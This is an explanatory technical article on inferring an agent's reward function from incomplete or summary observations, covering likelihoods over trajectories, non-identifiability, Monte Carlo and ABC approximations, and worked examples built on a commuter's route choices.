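# Inverse reinforcement learning from incomplete observations of strategic behaviour

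## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about its data

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent, such as a driver, a helicopter pilot or an animal, is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The answer is a reward function, a numerical score that the agent supposedly maximises over time. The problem reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies the score and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and Ng and Russell (2000) worked out three ways of solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

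An observer, meaning whoever tries to infer the reward, has reason to do so rather than copy the behaviour because the reward still applies when circumstances change. If a bridge closes, a list of the turns a commuter takes is useless, but knowing that she likes to travel beside water still helps to predict her new route. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known application to helicopter flight, in which researchers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

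### A commute as a decision process

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) uses the example of Alice, who can take several routes from home to work and cares about the scenery. Adding some invented details turns her commute into a small Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time.

A *state* is the situation Alice is in. Here the states are home, the park, a diversion around the park, and work, where the trip ends. An *action* is a choice she can make in a state. At home she can take the high street, which leads straight to work, or the lane. In the park she can take the lakeside path or the direct one. On the diversion she has only one action. *Transition probabilities*, written $T(s' \mid s,a)$, give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The lane takes her to the park on the 80% of mornings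 when the gate is open, and to the diversion on the other 20%. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is what an action is worth to her, for example 1 for the lakeside path, −1 for the diversion and 0 for everything else. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$. For a trip this short, $\gamma$ can be 1. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as "home, lane, park, lakeside path, work".

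### The inverse problem and the zero reward

In the inverse problem, the observer knows everything in this description except $r$. Ng and Russell's first two algorithms start from the agent's entire policy, as if Alice had said what she would do at every junction. Their third starts from a finite set of trajectories, which they call the more realistic case. That became the usual setting, and Arora and Doshi include in their formal definition the condition that all trajectories are "perfectly observed".

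With enough such data, the two starting points are nearly the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an observer can recover a policy by counting. Of the mornings when Alice is at home, the share on which she takes the lane converges to $\pi(\text{lane} \mid \text{home})$ as the record grows, provided she keeps returning to each state. The observer can estimate transition probabilities the same way.

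Even then the reward stays underdetermined, and the simplest proof is a reward of zero everywhere. If nothing is worth anything to Alice, every route earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the one she follows. The algebra agrees. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and that the observed policy always picks action $a_1$. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) recounts, Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

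$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 .$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix converts rewards into the long-run value of following $a_1$ from each state. The bracket before it compares taking one step with $a_1$ to taking one step with $a$, and the inequality requires that $a$ is never better. The left side is zero for any policy when $R = 0$.

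Observing more mornings does not help, since the zero reward fits a million perfect records as well as one. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those that make the observed policy stand out most from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to break ties, but the preference comes from the observer, not the data. The zero reward is only the most extreme case. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that infinitely many rewards remain feasible however many demonstrations there are.

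### The softmax-rational agent

Real commuters are not perfectly consistent, and a model that demands optimal behaviour breaks down at the first odd morning. Much of the field therefore assumes a softmax-rational agent, which picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Better options are likelier, never certain:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)} .$$

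$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how noisy the choices are. Cao and colleagues note that raising it makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it to zero recovers the agent that always picks a best action.

The values come from a pair of equations, the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right).$$

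The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, and the value of a state is a softened maximum over the values of its available actions. For a trip that ends, one can compute these values backwards from the end. Let $\lambda = 1$. The two paths in the park have values 1 and 0, so $V(\text{park}) = \log(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31$, and Alice takes the lakeside path with probability $e^{1-1.31} \approx 0.73$. The diversion has value −1, so the lane has value $0.8 \times 1.31 + 0.2 \times (-1) \approx 0.85$. The high street has value 0, so Alice takes the lane with probability of about 0.70.

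The park is worth 1.31, although the best path through it gives a reward of only 1, because the agent also gets a bonus for randomising between the park's two paths. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the soft equations describe an agent that maximises reward plus this bonus, which is the entropy of its choices. Some work avoids the bonus; for example, *Showing versus Doing*, a study of teaching by demonstration, applies the softmax to the ordinary values of a perfect planner. The lane is then worth 0.6, and Alice takes it about 65% of the time. "Softmax-rational" therefore covers models with slightly different predictions, and an observer who assumes the wrong one will infer a slightly wrong reward.

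Under the softmax assumption, the zero reward no longer explains every possible behaviour. An agent with no preferences would take the lakeside path on half of its visits to the park, so a long record of Alice taking it 73% of the time rules out the zero reward. Many different rewards still produce exactly the same policy, however, and ruling out the zero reward depends on Alice's lapses having the form that the model assumes.

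### How a full trajectory splits into steps

Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the reward, for instance how much Alice values water. The probability of a complete trajectory $\tau$ is a product with one pair of factors for each step:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

For "home, lane, park, lakeside path, work" that is $0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.73 \approx 0.41$. Read as a function of $\theta$, the same expression is the likelihood, which measures how well each candidate reward accounts for the record. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

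$$\log p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \text{terms without } \theta .$$

The transition factors go into the last term. Gleave and Toyer stress that these do not depend on the reward, so the observer can drop them when comparing rewards. Whether the gate was open that morning is not direct evidence of what Alice likes. The 80% still matters indirectly, because she takes it into account when she values the lane. Each recorded choice becomes a separate piece of evidence, and these pieces are added together.

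This makes fitting fairly easy. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes beside water and minutes in traffic. Gleave and Toyer show that the direction in which to adjust the weights is then the feature totals in Alice's record minus the totals predicted under the current guess. If she spends more time by the lake than predicted, the weight on water goes up.

If the observer learns only that the trip lasted thirty minutes, Alice could have taken either the lakeside path or the diversion, since both take that long. The probability of the record is then the sum over both trajectories, $0.41 + 0.70 \times 0.20 \approx 0.55$. The logarithm of this sum does not separate into one term per decision. The transition probabilities no longer drop out either, because the chance of a locked gate affects the relative probability of the two routes. Counting also fails, because the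 observer doesn't know on which mornings Alice was in the park. The sum is manageable with two trajectories, but the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the trip, as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski point out, and an exact calculation has to include every one that could have produced the record.

### Who fails to see what

"Partial observability" is ambiguous in this literature. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski separate three situations that it covers, which differ in who is missing the information.

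The agent itself may have incomplete observations. If Alice travels in fog and cannot tell which junction she has reached, she acts on a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the places where she might be. A partially observable Markov decision process models this situation. Even an observer with a flawless record of the trip has to reason about what Alice believed at each turn.

The observer may be uncertain about where someone was at each moment. For example, a phone's location signal puts Alice in the park with probability 0.6 and on the street beside it with probability 0.4. Each time step still has its own reading, so the observer can estimate how often she visited each place and then use standard methods.

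Or the observer may see only some function of the whole trajectory, such as the duration of the commute, which does not belong to any one step. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski call the rule that turns a trajectory into such an observation a summary function, written $\sigma$. They let it be random, so one trajectory can produce different observations. The complete record is the special case in which $\sigma$ returns the trajectory unchanged.

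These situations can occur together. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), the agent has to infer its state from a history of observations, and the expert data contain states but no actions. The three-way division does not quite capture another mismatch, in which the agent saw more than was recorded. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study this mismatch in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using data from intensive care, where a clinician may have acted on information missing from the patient's record.

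### Why records come as summaries

Few datasets contain full trajectories unless somebody collected them for this kind of inference. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski give five reasons. Physical limits can prevent observation, as when a lorry blocks a roadside camera or a sensor saturates. Cost is another reason, since logging a computer user's mouse clicks and keystrokes is far easier than tracking the user's eyes. Storage and bandwidth are also limited, so a vehicle tracker might transmit only the start and end of each journey. In poker or the video game StarCraft, opponents hide their positions and moves when they can. Privacy rules may allow an organisation to release only anonymous summaries, as when a transport authority publishes journey times but not routes.

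Mathematically, each of these is a function $\sigma$ from the trajectory to what the observer sees. They differ in how safely one can assume that $\sigma$ is a fixed rule. Whether a lorry blocks the camera doesn't depend on what Alice wants, but a poker player chooses what to hide, and her choice depends on her cards and on how she thinks her opponent will interpret it.

### Two meanings of "strategic"

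In game theory, an agent is strategic if her best choice depends on what others choose and theirs depends on hers. The poker player is strategic in this sense, but Alice, so far, is not. *Inference of Strategic Behavior based on Incomplete Observation Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) uses the word without defining it, but its examples make the meaning clear enough. In one, an agent crosses a grid to reach its centre, and in the other, a person searches a computer menu. Both plan over several steps, giving up something now for something better later, but neither faces anyone who reacts to their choices.

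Suppose Alice and her neighbour Bob can each drive to work by a bridge or a tunnel. Either road takes twenty minutes for a driver who has it alone and thirty if both use it. A player's reward in a game is usually called a payoff, and here it is minus the travel time in minutes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is an equilibrium for Alice to take the tunnel and Bob the bridge, or the reverse. It is also an equilibrium for each to choose by tossing a fair coin every morning, because both roads then take each driver twenty-five minutes on average and neither driver gains by favouring one.

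Regret measures how far a player is from such a position. It is how much more the player could have earned by a different strategy, with the others' play held fixed:

$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{x_i'} u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - u_i(x_i, x_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $x_i$ its strategy and $x_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone else. If both drivers take the bridge, each has a regret of ten minutes. At a Nash equilibrium every player's regret is zero, and wherever every regret is zero the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

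An observer who confuses the two meanings can draw badly wrong conclusions even from a perfect record. Alice is indifferent between the two roads but takes the tunnel every day to avoid Bob. Someone who models her as a lone planner on empty roads will conclude that she likes tunnels. Treating Bob as part of the traffic in the transition probabilities corrects the inference as long as he keeps to the bridge, but it gives wrong predictions once Alice changes her route and Bob changes his in response.

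## Inferring rewards from a summary of each trajectory

When an observer gets only a summary of each trip, even a lone planner's goals are hard to work out. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski turned this situation into a formal problem, which they call inverse reinforcement learning from summary data. The observer has:

- a set of summaries $y_1, \dots, y_N$, one for each trajectory the agent took;
- the summary function $\sigma$, in the form of the probability $P(y \mid \tau)$ that trajectory $\tau$ produces summary $y$;
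- a Markov decision process that is complete except for some unknown parameters $\theta$;
- optionally a prior, meaning probabilities for the possible values of $\theta$ before any data come in.

The task is to find either a single best value of $\theta$ or the posterior $P(\theta \mid y_1, \dots, y_N)$. Usually $\theta$ describes the reward, but the definition allows any unknown number in the process, such as the chance that the park gate is open. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume that the agent behaves optimally for the true $\theta$, but the formulas below only require a rule that turns $\theta$ into a policy, so they also work for a softmax-rational agent.

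### The likelihood as a sum over trajectories

As with the thirty-minute trip, the likelihood of a summary is a sum over the trajectories that could lie behind it, each weighted by its probability. This is called marginalising:

$$P(y \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(y, \tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(y \mid \tau)\, P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The first step adds up the probabilities of the separate ways $y$ could have come about. The second splits each joint probability into two factors and drops $\theta$ from the first. This assumes that once the trajectory is fixed, what the agent wants has no further effect on what the observer sees. The assumption holds for a clock, but it may not hold for a poker player who hides more when she has more to gain.

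For $N$ independent trips the probabilities multiply. Writing out $P(\tau \mid \theta)$ step by step gives the exact likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{\tau} P(y_i \mid \tau)\; p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Transport researchers were using the same kind of sum a decade earlier. Bierlaire and Frejinger (2007), in *Route choice modeling with network-free data*, studied long-distance car trips in Switzerland that people had described over the telephone, naming the start, the destination and at most three places in between. Their version of $P(y \mid \tau)$, which they call the measurement equation, is 1 if a route passes through all the named places in the right order and 0 otherwise. The usual alternative was to reconstruct one route per trip, for instance by joining the named places with the shortest path. Bierlaire and Frejinger argue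 that this introduces bias. An observer who fills the gaps with shortest paths builds a preference for short routes into the data and then infers that preference from it.

They had 940 trips and generated 45 candidate routes for each pair of endpoints. They had to leave out 160 trips because the description matched either all of the candidates or none. The sum is 1 if every route matches and 0 if none does, whatever the driver's preferences are, so a summary is informative only if it rules out some of the candidates but not all.

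### Full records and feature averages

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, $\sigma$ is the identity, so $P(y \mid \tau)$ is 1 for the recorded trajectory and 0 for all others. Only one term of the sum is nonzero, and its logarithm is again a sum over steps.

Another summary has been in use since Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted a machine to learn a task such as driving from an expert. They describe each state by a list of features $f(s)$, for example whether the car is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted feature totals it collects on average:

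$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

The observer estimates the feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ by averaging over the recorded trips, which discards the order of events and everything particular to one trip. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\theta \cdot f(s)$, a policy's expected reward is $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same $\mu$ have the same expected reward under any weights. Matching the expert's $\mu$ is therefore enough for a machine that only has to drive as well as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm need not recover the expert's true reward.

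For an observer who does want the reward, the cost of averaging depends on how the agent chooses. In Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent applies a softmax to whole trajectories. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory with feature totals $f_\tau$ is $\exp(\theta \cdot f_\tau)/Z(\theta)$, where $Z(\theta)$ adds up the numerators over all trajectories. The log-likelihood of $m$ complete trajectories is then

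$$m\left(\theta \cdot \bar f - \log Z(\theta)\right),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of their feature totals. The data enter only through $\bar f$, so under this model an observer with nothing but the averages can learn as much about $\theta$ as one with the full log. The duration of a trip has no such guarantee, unless time is all that the agent cares about.

### The cost of the sum

With four possible moves at each step, there are about 17 million sequences of twelve moves. Doubling the length squares the number, to about 280 trillion. A summary that gives the length as twenty-four steps rules out all shorter trajectories, but too many remain to list. To compute the exact sum on small grids, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski kept only trajectories of at most twelve steps.

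Exponential growth is a property of listing the trajectories, though, and for some summaries there is a way around it. Vehicle trackers often lose their signal, which leaves two recorded road segments with an unknown stretch between them. Mai, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations*, show that one can find the total probability of all the paths across such a gap by solving a system of linear equations, without listing a single path. Durations allow a similar shortcut. Let $g_t(s)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ after $t$ steps and has not yet arrived. Then

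$$g_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} g_t(s)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a)$$

for every $s'$ other than the destination, and the same sum taken at the destination is the probability that the trip lasts exactly $t+1$ steps. The work grows in proportion to the length of the trip.

This works because the calculation only has to keep track of one extra number, the time elapsed so far. If the summary were the number of different streets Alice used, the calculation would have to keep track of which streets she had already visited, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of streets. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski wanted methods that work for any $\sigma$, so they could not rely on such shortcuts and approximated the sum with simulated trajectories.

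### Alice's commute by the clock

A smaller version of Alice's commute shows what durations can reveal. She is softmax-rational with temperature 1 and loses 0.5 units of utility per minute of travel. She can take a main road, which takes 10 minutes, or a route through the park, which takes 14 but is worth an extra $\theta$ to her. The values are $-5$ and $\theta - 7$, so

$$P(\text{14 minutes}) = \frac{e^{\theta-7}}{e^{\theta-7} + e^{-5}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2-\theta}}.$$

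Seven of the ten durations the observer has are 14 minutes. The likelihood is highest where the probability of a 14-minute trip equals 0.7, which gives $\theta = 2 + \ln(7/3) \approx 2.85$. At this value, the park is worth a little under six minutes of travel to her. Each duration belongs to exactly one route, so recording only the durations loses no information about which route she took. The remaining uncertainty, a standard error of about 0.7, comes from having only ten trips.

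Now add a second 14-minute route, past a market, which is worth an extra $\phi$. Two trajectories produce the same summary, and the sum has two terms:

$$P(\text{14 minutes}) = \frac{(e^{\theta} + e^{\phi})\,e^{-7}}{(e^{\theta} + e^{\phi})\,e^{-7} + e^{-5}}.$$

Setting this to 0.7 gives $e^\theta + e^\phi = \tfrac{7}{3}e^2 \approx 17.24$, and every pair $(\theta, \phi)$ on this curve fits equally well. Alice may love the park and hardly care for the market, or the reverse. Ten thousand more durations would determine the curve more precisely without favouring any point on it.

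Full trajectories favour one point on the curve. Suppose six of the ten trips went through the park, one went past the market and three took the main road. Then $e^{\theta-2} = 6/3$ and $e^{\phi-2} = 1/3$, so $\theta \approx 2.69$ and $\phi \approx 0.90$. The standard error of $\phi$ is about 1.2 because only one trip went past the market, but it shrinks as more trajectories are observed. Durations alone cannot identify the point on the curve, however many are observed.

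Some predictions suffer from this and others do not:

| Park bonus θ | Market bonus φ | 14-minute trips now | 14-minute trips if the main road slows to 12 minutes | 14-minute trips if the park closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.79 | 0.00 | 70% | 86% | 12% |
| 2.69 | 0.90 | 70% | 86% | 25% |
| 2.15 | 2.15 | 70% | 86% | 54% |
| 0.90 | 2.69 | 70% | 86% | 67% |

Slowing the main road changes the appeal of both scenic routes equally, so its effect depends only on the sum $e^\theta + e^\phi$, which the durations determine. Closing the park leaves the market as the only scenic route, and the durations give very little information about the market's appeal alone.

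If roadworks added four minutes to the market route, only market trips would take 18 minutes, so an observer could identify every route from the trip's duration. Even an observer who learned only whether Alice had used the main road could narrow down her values. If she values the park at 2.69 and the market at 0.90, the share of trips off the main road falls from 70% to 67%. If the values are swapped, it falls to 38%. The new share defines a second curve of possible values, which crosses the first at one point. If her tastes have not changed, that point gives her values.

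The curve also depends on the model of Alice. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. A softmax over whole routes gives each a probability of one third. A softmax at each junction, applied to the value of the best continuation, gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. If Alice's park and market routes began on the same road, the value of that road under the second model would be the value of the better route. The durations would then imply $\max(\theta, \phi) = 2.85$, so one of the scenic routes would be worth exactly 2.85 and the other at most 2.85.

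### Why the observer has to know σ

All of this assumes that the recorded durations are accurate. In the two-route version, suppose that Alice's tracker sometimes stops late after she has parked, so that one in five of her 10-minute trips is recorded as 14 minutes. She then needs to take the park route on only 62.5% of mornings for 70% of her recorded trips to be long, and $\theta$ drops to 2.51. If the tracker makes this mistake on half of her 10-minute trips, she takes the park route on 40% of mornings and $\theta$ is 1.59. The ten durations fit all three explanations equally well, so an observer who knows nothing about $\sigma$ cannot tell how many of the long trips are due to a taste for parks and how many to tracker errors.

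Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest estimating an unknown $\sigma$ from cases where full trajectories are available. The observer may need only a few of these to estimate how often the tracker is wrong, and they can come from any driver with the same device. The observer can then use the many easily collected summaries as evidence about Alice.

Mohammadpour and Frejinger (2022), in *Arc travel time and path choice model estimation subsumed*, deal with a real case of a partly unknown $\sigma$. Their records of New York taxi trips contain the start, destination and duration, but no route. The travel time on each street was also unknown, so they estimated these times together with the drivers' preferences, using a likelihood that sums over routes. Estimating the two in turn can fail. In their toy example, a driver has two roads, one of which takes 1 unit of time, and the trip took 2. To bring the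 expected duration up to 2, the observer raises the estimated time for the other road. The model then predicts that drivers avoid that road, so the estimate has to rise again, and it grows without limit.

Trained on 200,000 trips, their method predicted durations with a typical error of about a third, slightly better than a method that assumes every driver takes the fastest route. In three runs on the same data, it inferred that drivers disliked a left turn as much as 8, 9 and 4 seconds of driving on a main road, respectively, while the prediction error barely changed. The runs differ because the fitting procedure is random, but the estimate could double without harming the predictions, so durations constrain it only weakly.

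Their likelihood can also combine complete and incomplete records by adding the log-likelihoods, without having to choose a weight for each kind. For Alice, thousands of durations would determine $e^\theta + e^\phi$, and a few tracked trips would show how that sum divides between park and market.

### What a single best answer hides

A program that searches for the most likely values would return one point on Alice's curve, and the starting point of its search would determine which one. The output would look the same as if the problem had only one answer. A posterior shows the whole curve. Suppose the observer starts by treating all pairs of values between 0 and 3 as equally likely, and 70% of a very large number of commutes last 14 minutes. The posterior then lies along the full length of the curve, with even odds on whether Alice prefers the park or the market.

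Reducing the posterior to its mean brings the problem back. The mean is about 1.88 for both routes, which predicts 64% long trips, not 70%. The curve bulges outwards, so the average of its points falls inside it and fits the data worse than any point on it.

Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, sets out what happens to a posterior in such cases. Write $c$ for the combination that the data determine, here $e^\theta + e^\phi$. The posterior factorises as

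$$p(c, \theta \mid \text{data}) = p(c \mid \text{data})\; p(\theta \mid c).$$

The first factor narrows as data accumulate, while the second comes from the prior and never changes. If the observer starts out giving each pair of values that favours the park three times the probability of its mirror image, the odds that Alice prefers the park will still be three to one after a million durations. Those odds can look like a finding, but comparing the posterior with the prior shows which parts have changed.

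It is not always obvious in advance which combination of reward parameters the data will leave undetermined. In one of Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's tests, an agent crossed a grid with two kinds of terrain that each carried a penalty, and the observer knew only where the agent started and how many steps it took. The posterior constrained the ratio of the two penalties well but left their overall size uncertain, which a point estimate could not have shown.

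Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same argument for the case where the observer has complete records. They use the posterior to find policies that perform well across the plausible rewards, and to choose which demonstration to ask for next. For Alice, the forecasts differ most on what she does when the park is closed, so the observer would learn more from one morning with the gate locked than from another year of ordinary durations.

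## Inferring rewards by simulation

Calculating Alice's curve required a formula for the probability of each duration, but most summaries have no convenient formula, and the exact sum over trajectories takes too long to compute. Simulation is easier. Given a guess at Alice's reward, a program can compute her policy, simulate a thousand commutes and record how long each takes. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski use this idea to approximate the likelihood in two ways.

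### Averaging over simulated trips

The simpler approximation is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over random simulations. For a candidate $\theta$, the program simulates $M$ trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_M$ and averages the probability that each would have produced the recorded summary $y$:

$$\hat P(y \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{P(y \mid \tau_m)\, P(\tau_m \mid \theta)}{P(\tau_m \mid \theta)} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid \tau_m).$$

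The numerator in the middle expression is a term of the exact sum. Estimating a sum from a random sample of its terms requires dividing each sampled term by the probability of drawing it. The simulator draws trajectory $\tau$ with probability $P(\tau \mid \theta)$, which is also a factor of the term, so this probability cancels. Likely trajectories still get more weight because the simulator draws them more often.

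Because of the cancellation, the observer needs only a program that draws the next state at random and doesn't have to write down the transition probabilities. There can even be infinitely many states and actions. In the two-route version of Alice's commute, with the park bonus at its best-fitting value of 2.85, about 700 of 1,000 simulated trips take 14 minutes, so the estimated probability of a 14-minute record is about 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.014.

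A rare summary may never appear in the simulations, which makes its estimated probability zero. If its true probability is one in a thousand, for example, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 simulated trips produces it. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the records, so a single zero rules out the candidate, however well it fits the rest. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore add $1/M$ to each estimate. With 1,000 simulations, this barely changes an estimate of 0.70 but doubles an estimate of 0.001.

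The added constant doesn't help if the summaries are so detailed that no simulated trip ever matches one, for instance if Alice's clock records milliseconds. Every candidate then gets the same score. Full trajectories have this problem too, so the estimate works worst on the data that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning handles best.

### Accepting near misses

Approximate Bayesian computation, or ABC, also counts simulations that come close. The program simulates a whole dataset of trips, applies the summary function to each, and measures how far the result $Y_{\text{sim}}$ is from the real data $Y$. This distance is the discrepancy, $\delta$. The approximate likelihood is the probability that the discrepancy stays within a threshold $\varepsilon$:

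$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = P\left(\delta(Y_{\text{sim}}, Y) \le \varepsilon \mid \theta\right).$$

The observer now needs only a way to generate a summary from a trajectory, not a formula for $P(y \mid \tau)$. If $\delta$ is zero only for identical datasets, a threshold of zero recovers the exact likelihood, but identical datasets rarely occur.

Alice's ten commutes, seven of them long, illustrate the effect of the threshold. Let the discrepancy be the difference between the simulated and the real number of long trips. A park bonus of 2.85 makes each trip long with probability 0.7, and a bonus of 2 lowers that probability to 0.5.

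| Threshold | Share of simulations within it, θ = 2.85 | Share of simulations within it, θ = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 trips | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| 1 trip | 70% | 37% | 1.9 |
| 3 trips | 99% | 83% | 1.2 |

A threshold of zero gives the same ratio as the exact likelihood, but it discards almost three quarters of the simulations even at the best value. A threshold of three trips discards almost none but barely distinguishes the two values. *Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide by Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), describes the same trade-off between accuracy and the number of usable simulations.

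The choice of discrepancy matters as much, because it determines which features of the data count. If it compared only average durations, ten trips of 12 minutes would perfectly match five of 10 minutes and five of 14. A good discrepancy is harder to design when the summary contains more numbers. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski recommend basing it on knowledge of the task or on a trained classifier.

### Choosing which rewards to try

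Both methods score one candidate $\theta$ at a time, and for each candidate the program must first find a good policy, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. In *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016) needed 20 million training episodes and about six hours per candidate. At that rate, trying every combination of 20 values for each of three parameters would take one processor more than five years.

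The solution in both studies is a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the scores of candidates nobody has tried. They use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar parameter values have similar scores. For every $\theta$ it gives a predicted score $\mu(\theta)$ and a standard deviation $s(\theta)$, which is larger far from the candidates already tried. Bayesian optimisation then uses both numbers to decide where to look next:

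1. Choose a $\theta$ that the surrogate predicts to be good or is very uncertain about. For a discrepancy, where low is good, one rule is to minimise $\mu(\theta) - s(\theta)$.
2. Solve the reinforcement learning problem for that $\theta$.
3. Simulate trajectories with the resulting policy.
4. Compute the Monte Carlo log-likelihood or the ABC discrepancy.
5. Add the result to the surrogate's data and start again.

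In the Monte Carlo version, the finished surrogate is an estimate of the log-likelihood for all $\theta$. The ABC version sets $\varepsilon$ to the lowest discrepancy that the surrogate predicts anywhere, and computes

$$L(\theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \mu(\theta)}{s(\theta)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best candidate gets 0.5, and a candidate whose predicted discrepancy is two standard deviations higher gets about 0.02. Because the threshold depends on the best candidate, this procedure produces a respectable-looking posterior even when no candidate fits the data. The observer has to check separately how large the remaining discrepancy is.

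The surrogate also needs scores that change smoothly with $\theta$, but they may jump if the agent always takes the best action. Without the softmax, the predicted share of long trips jumps from 0 to 100% as the bonus for Alice's park route rises past 2. Chance events and varied starting points soften such jumps. Even when the scores are smooth, the surrogate only estimates them between the tested points. When Kangasrääsiö and Kaski computed likelihoods from its average prediction alone, the results were often unrealistically narrow, so they also included its uncertainty.

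### Terrain penalties from step counts

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski first tested the methods on the grid world whose penalties had a well-determined ratio and an uncertain size. A simulated agent starts from a random cell at the edge of a square grid and heads for the centre. Each step lowers its reward by 0.05 plus a penalty of up to 1 for each kind of terrain, such as swamp or forest, in the cell it enters. On one move in twenty, the agent doesn't go in the direction it intended. The observer has a map and must infer the penalties for two or three kinds of terrain from the starting cells and step counts.

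The computing time for the exact likelihood rose steeply with grid size. The two approximations, with 1,000 simulated trajectories each, slowed down much less. On grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 cells, where the exact calculation was still possible, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found no statistically significant difference over 30 repetitions in how well the three methods recovered the penalties and predicted the lengths of new trips. All three beat random guessing. On larger grids, the approximations still recovered the penalties.

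Thirty repetitions could easily be too few to detect a small difference. The test conditions were also favourable, since the observer's model of the agent was correct and the true penalties were evenly spaced (0.33 and 0.67, or 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), partly to make them easier to identify. The twelve-step limit that kept the exact calculation manageable excluded 3% of the trips on the smaller grid and 7% on the larger one.

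Each step reduces the agent's reward only slightly, which probably explains why the ratio of the penalties was easier to infer than their size. A detour of two extra steps reduces the reward by 0.10, so the agent does better to avoid a swamp cell whether the penalty is 0.3 or 0.6, and doubling all the penalties leaves most routes unchanged. Changing the ratio affects routes more, because some trips have to cross either swamp or forest. How well the penalties could be inferred also depended on the layout of the terrain. The step counts determined both penalties accurately on one random grid but neither on another.

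### Searching a menu

Both studies tested their methods on data from an experiment in which 21 participants looked for a given item in a computer menu of eight. The item was missing in about one trial in ten. The model is an agent that can look at an item, select it or give up. In Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's version, the agent loses one point per millisecond, gains 10,000 for the right answer and loses 10,000 for giving up when the item is there. The fitting used only the time each search took and whether the item was present. The experimenters had also recorded eye movements, which provided a check on how the fitted agent searched.

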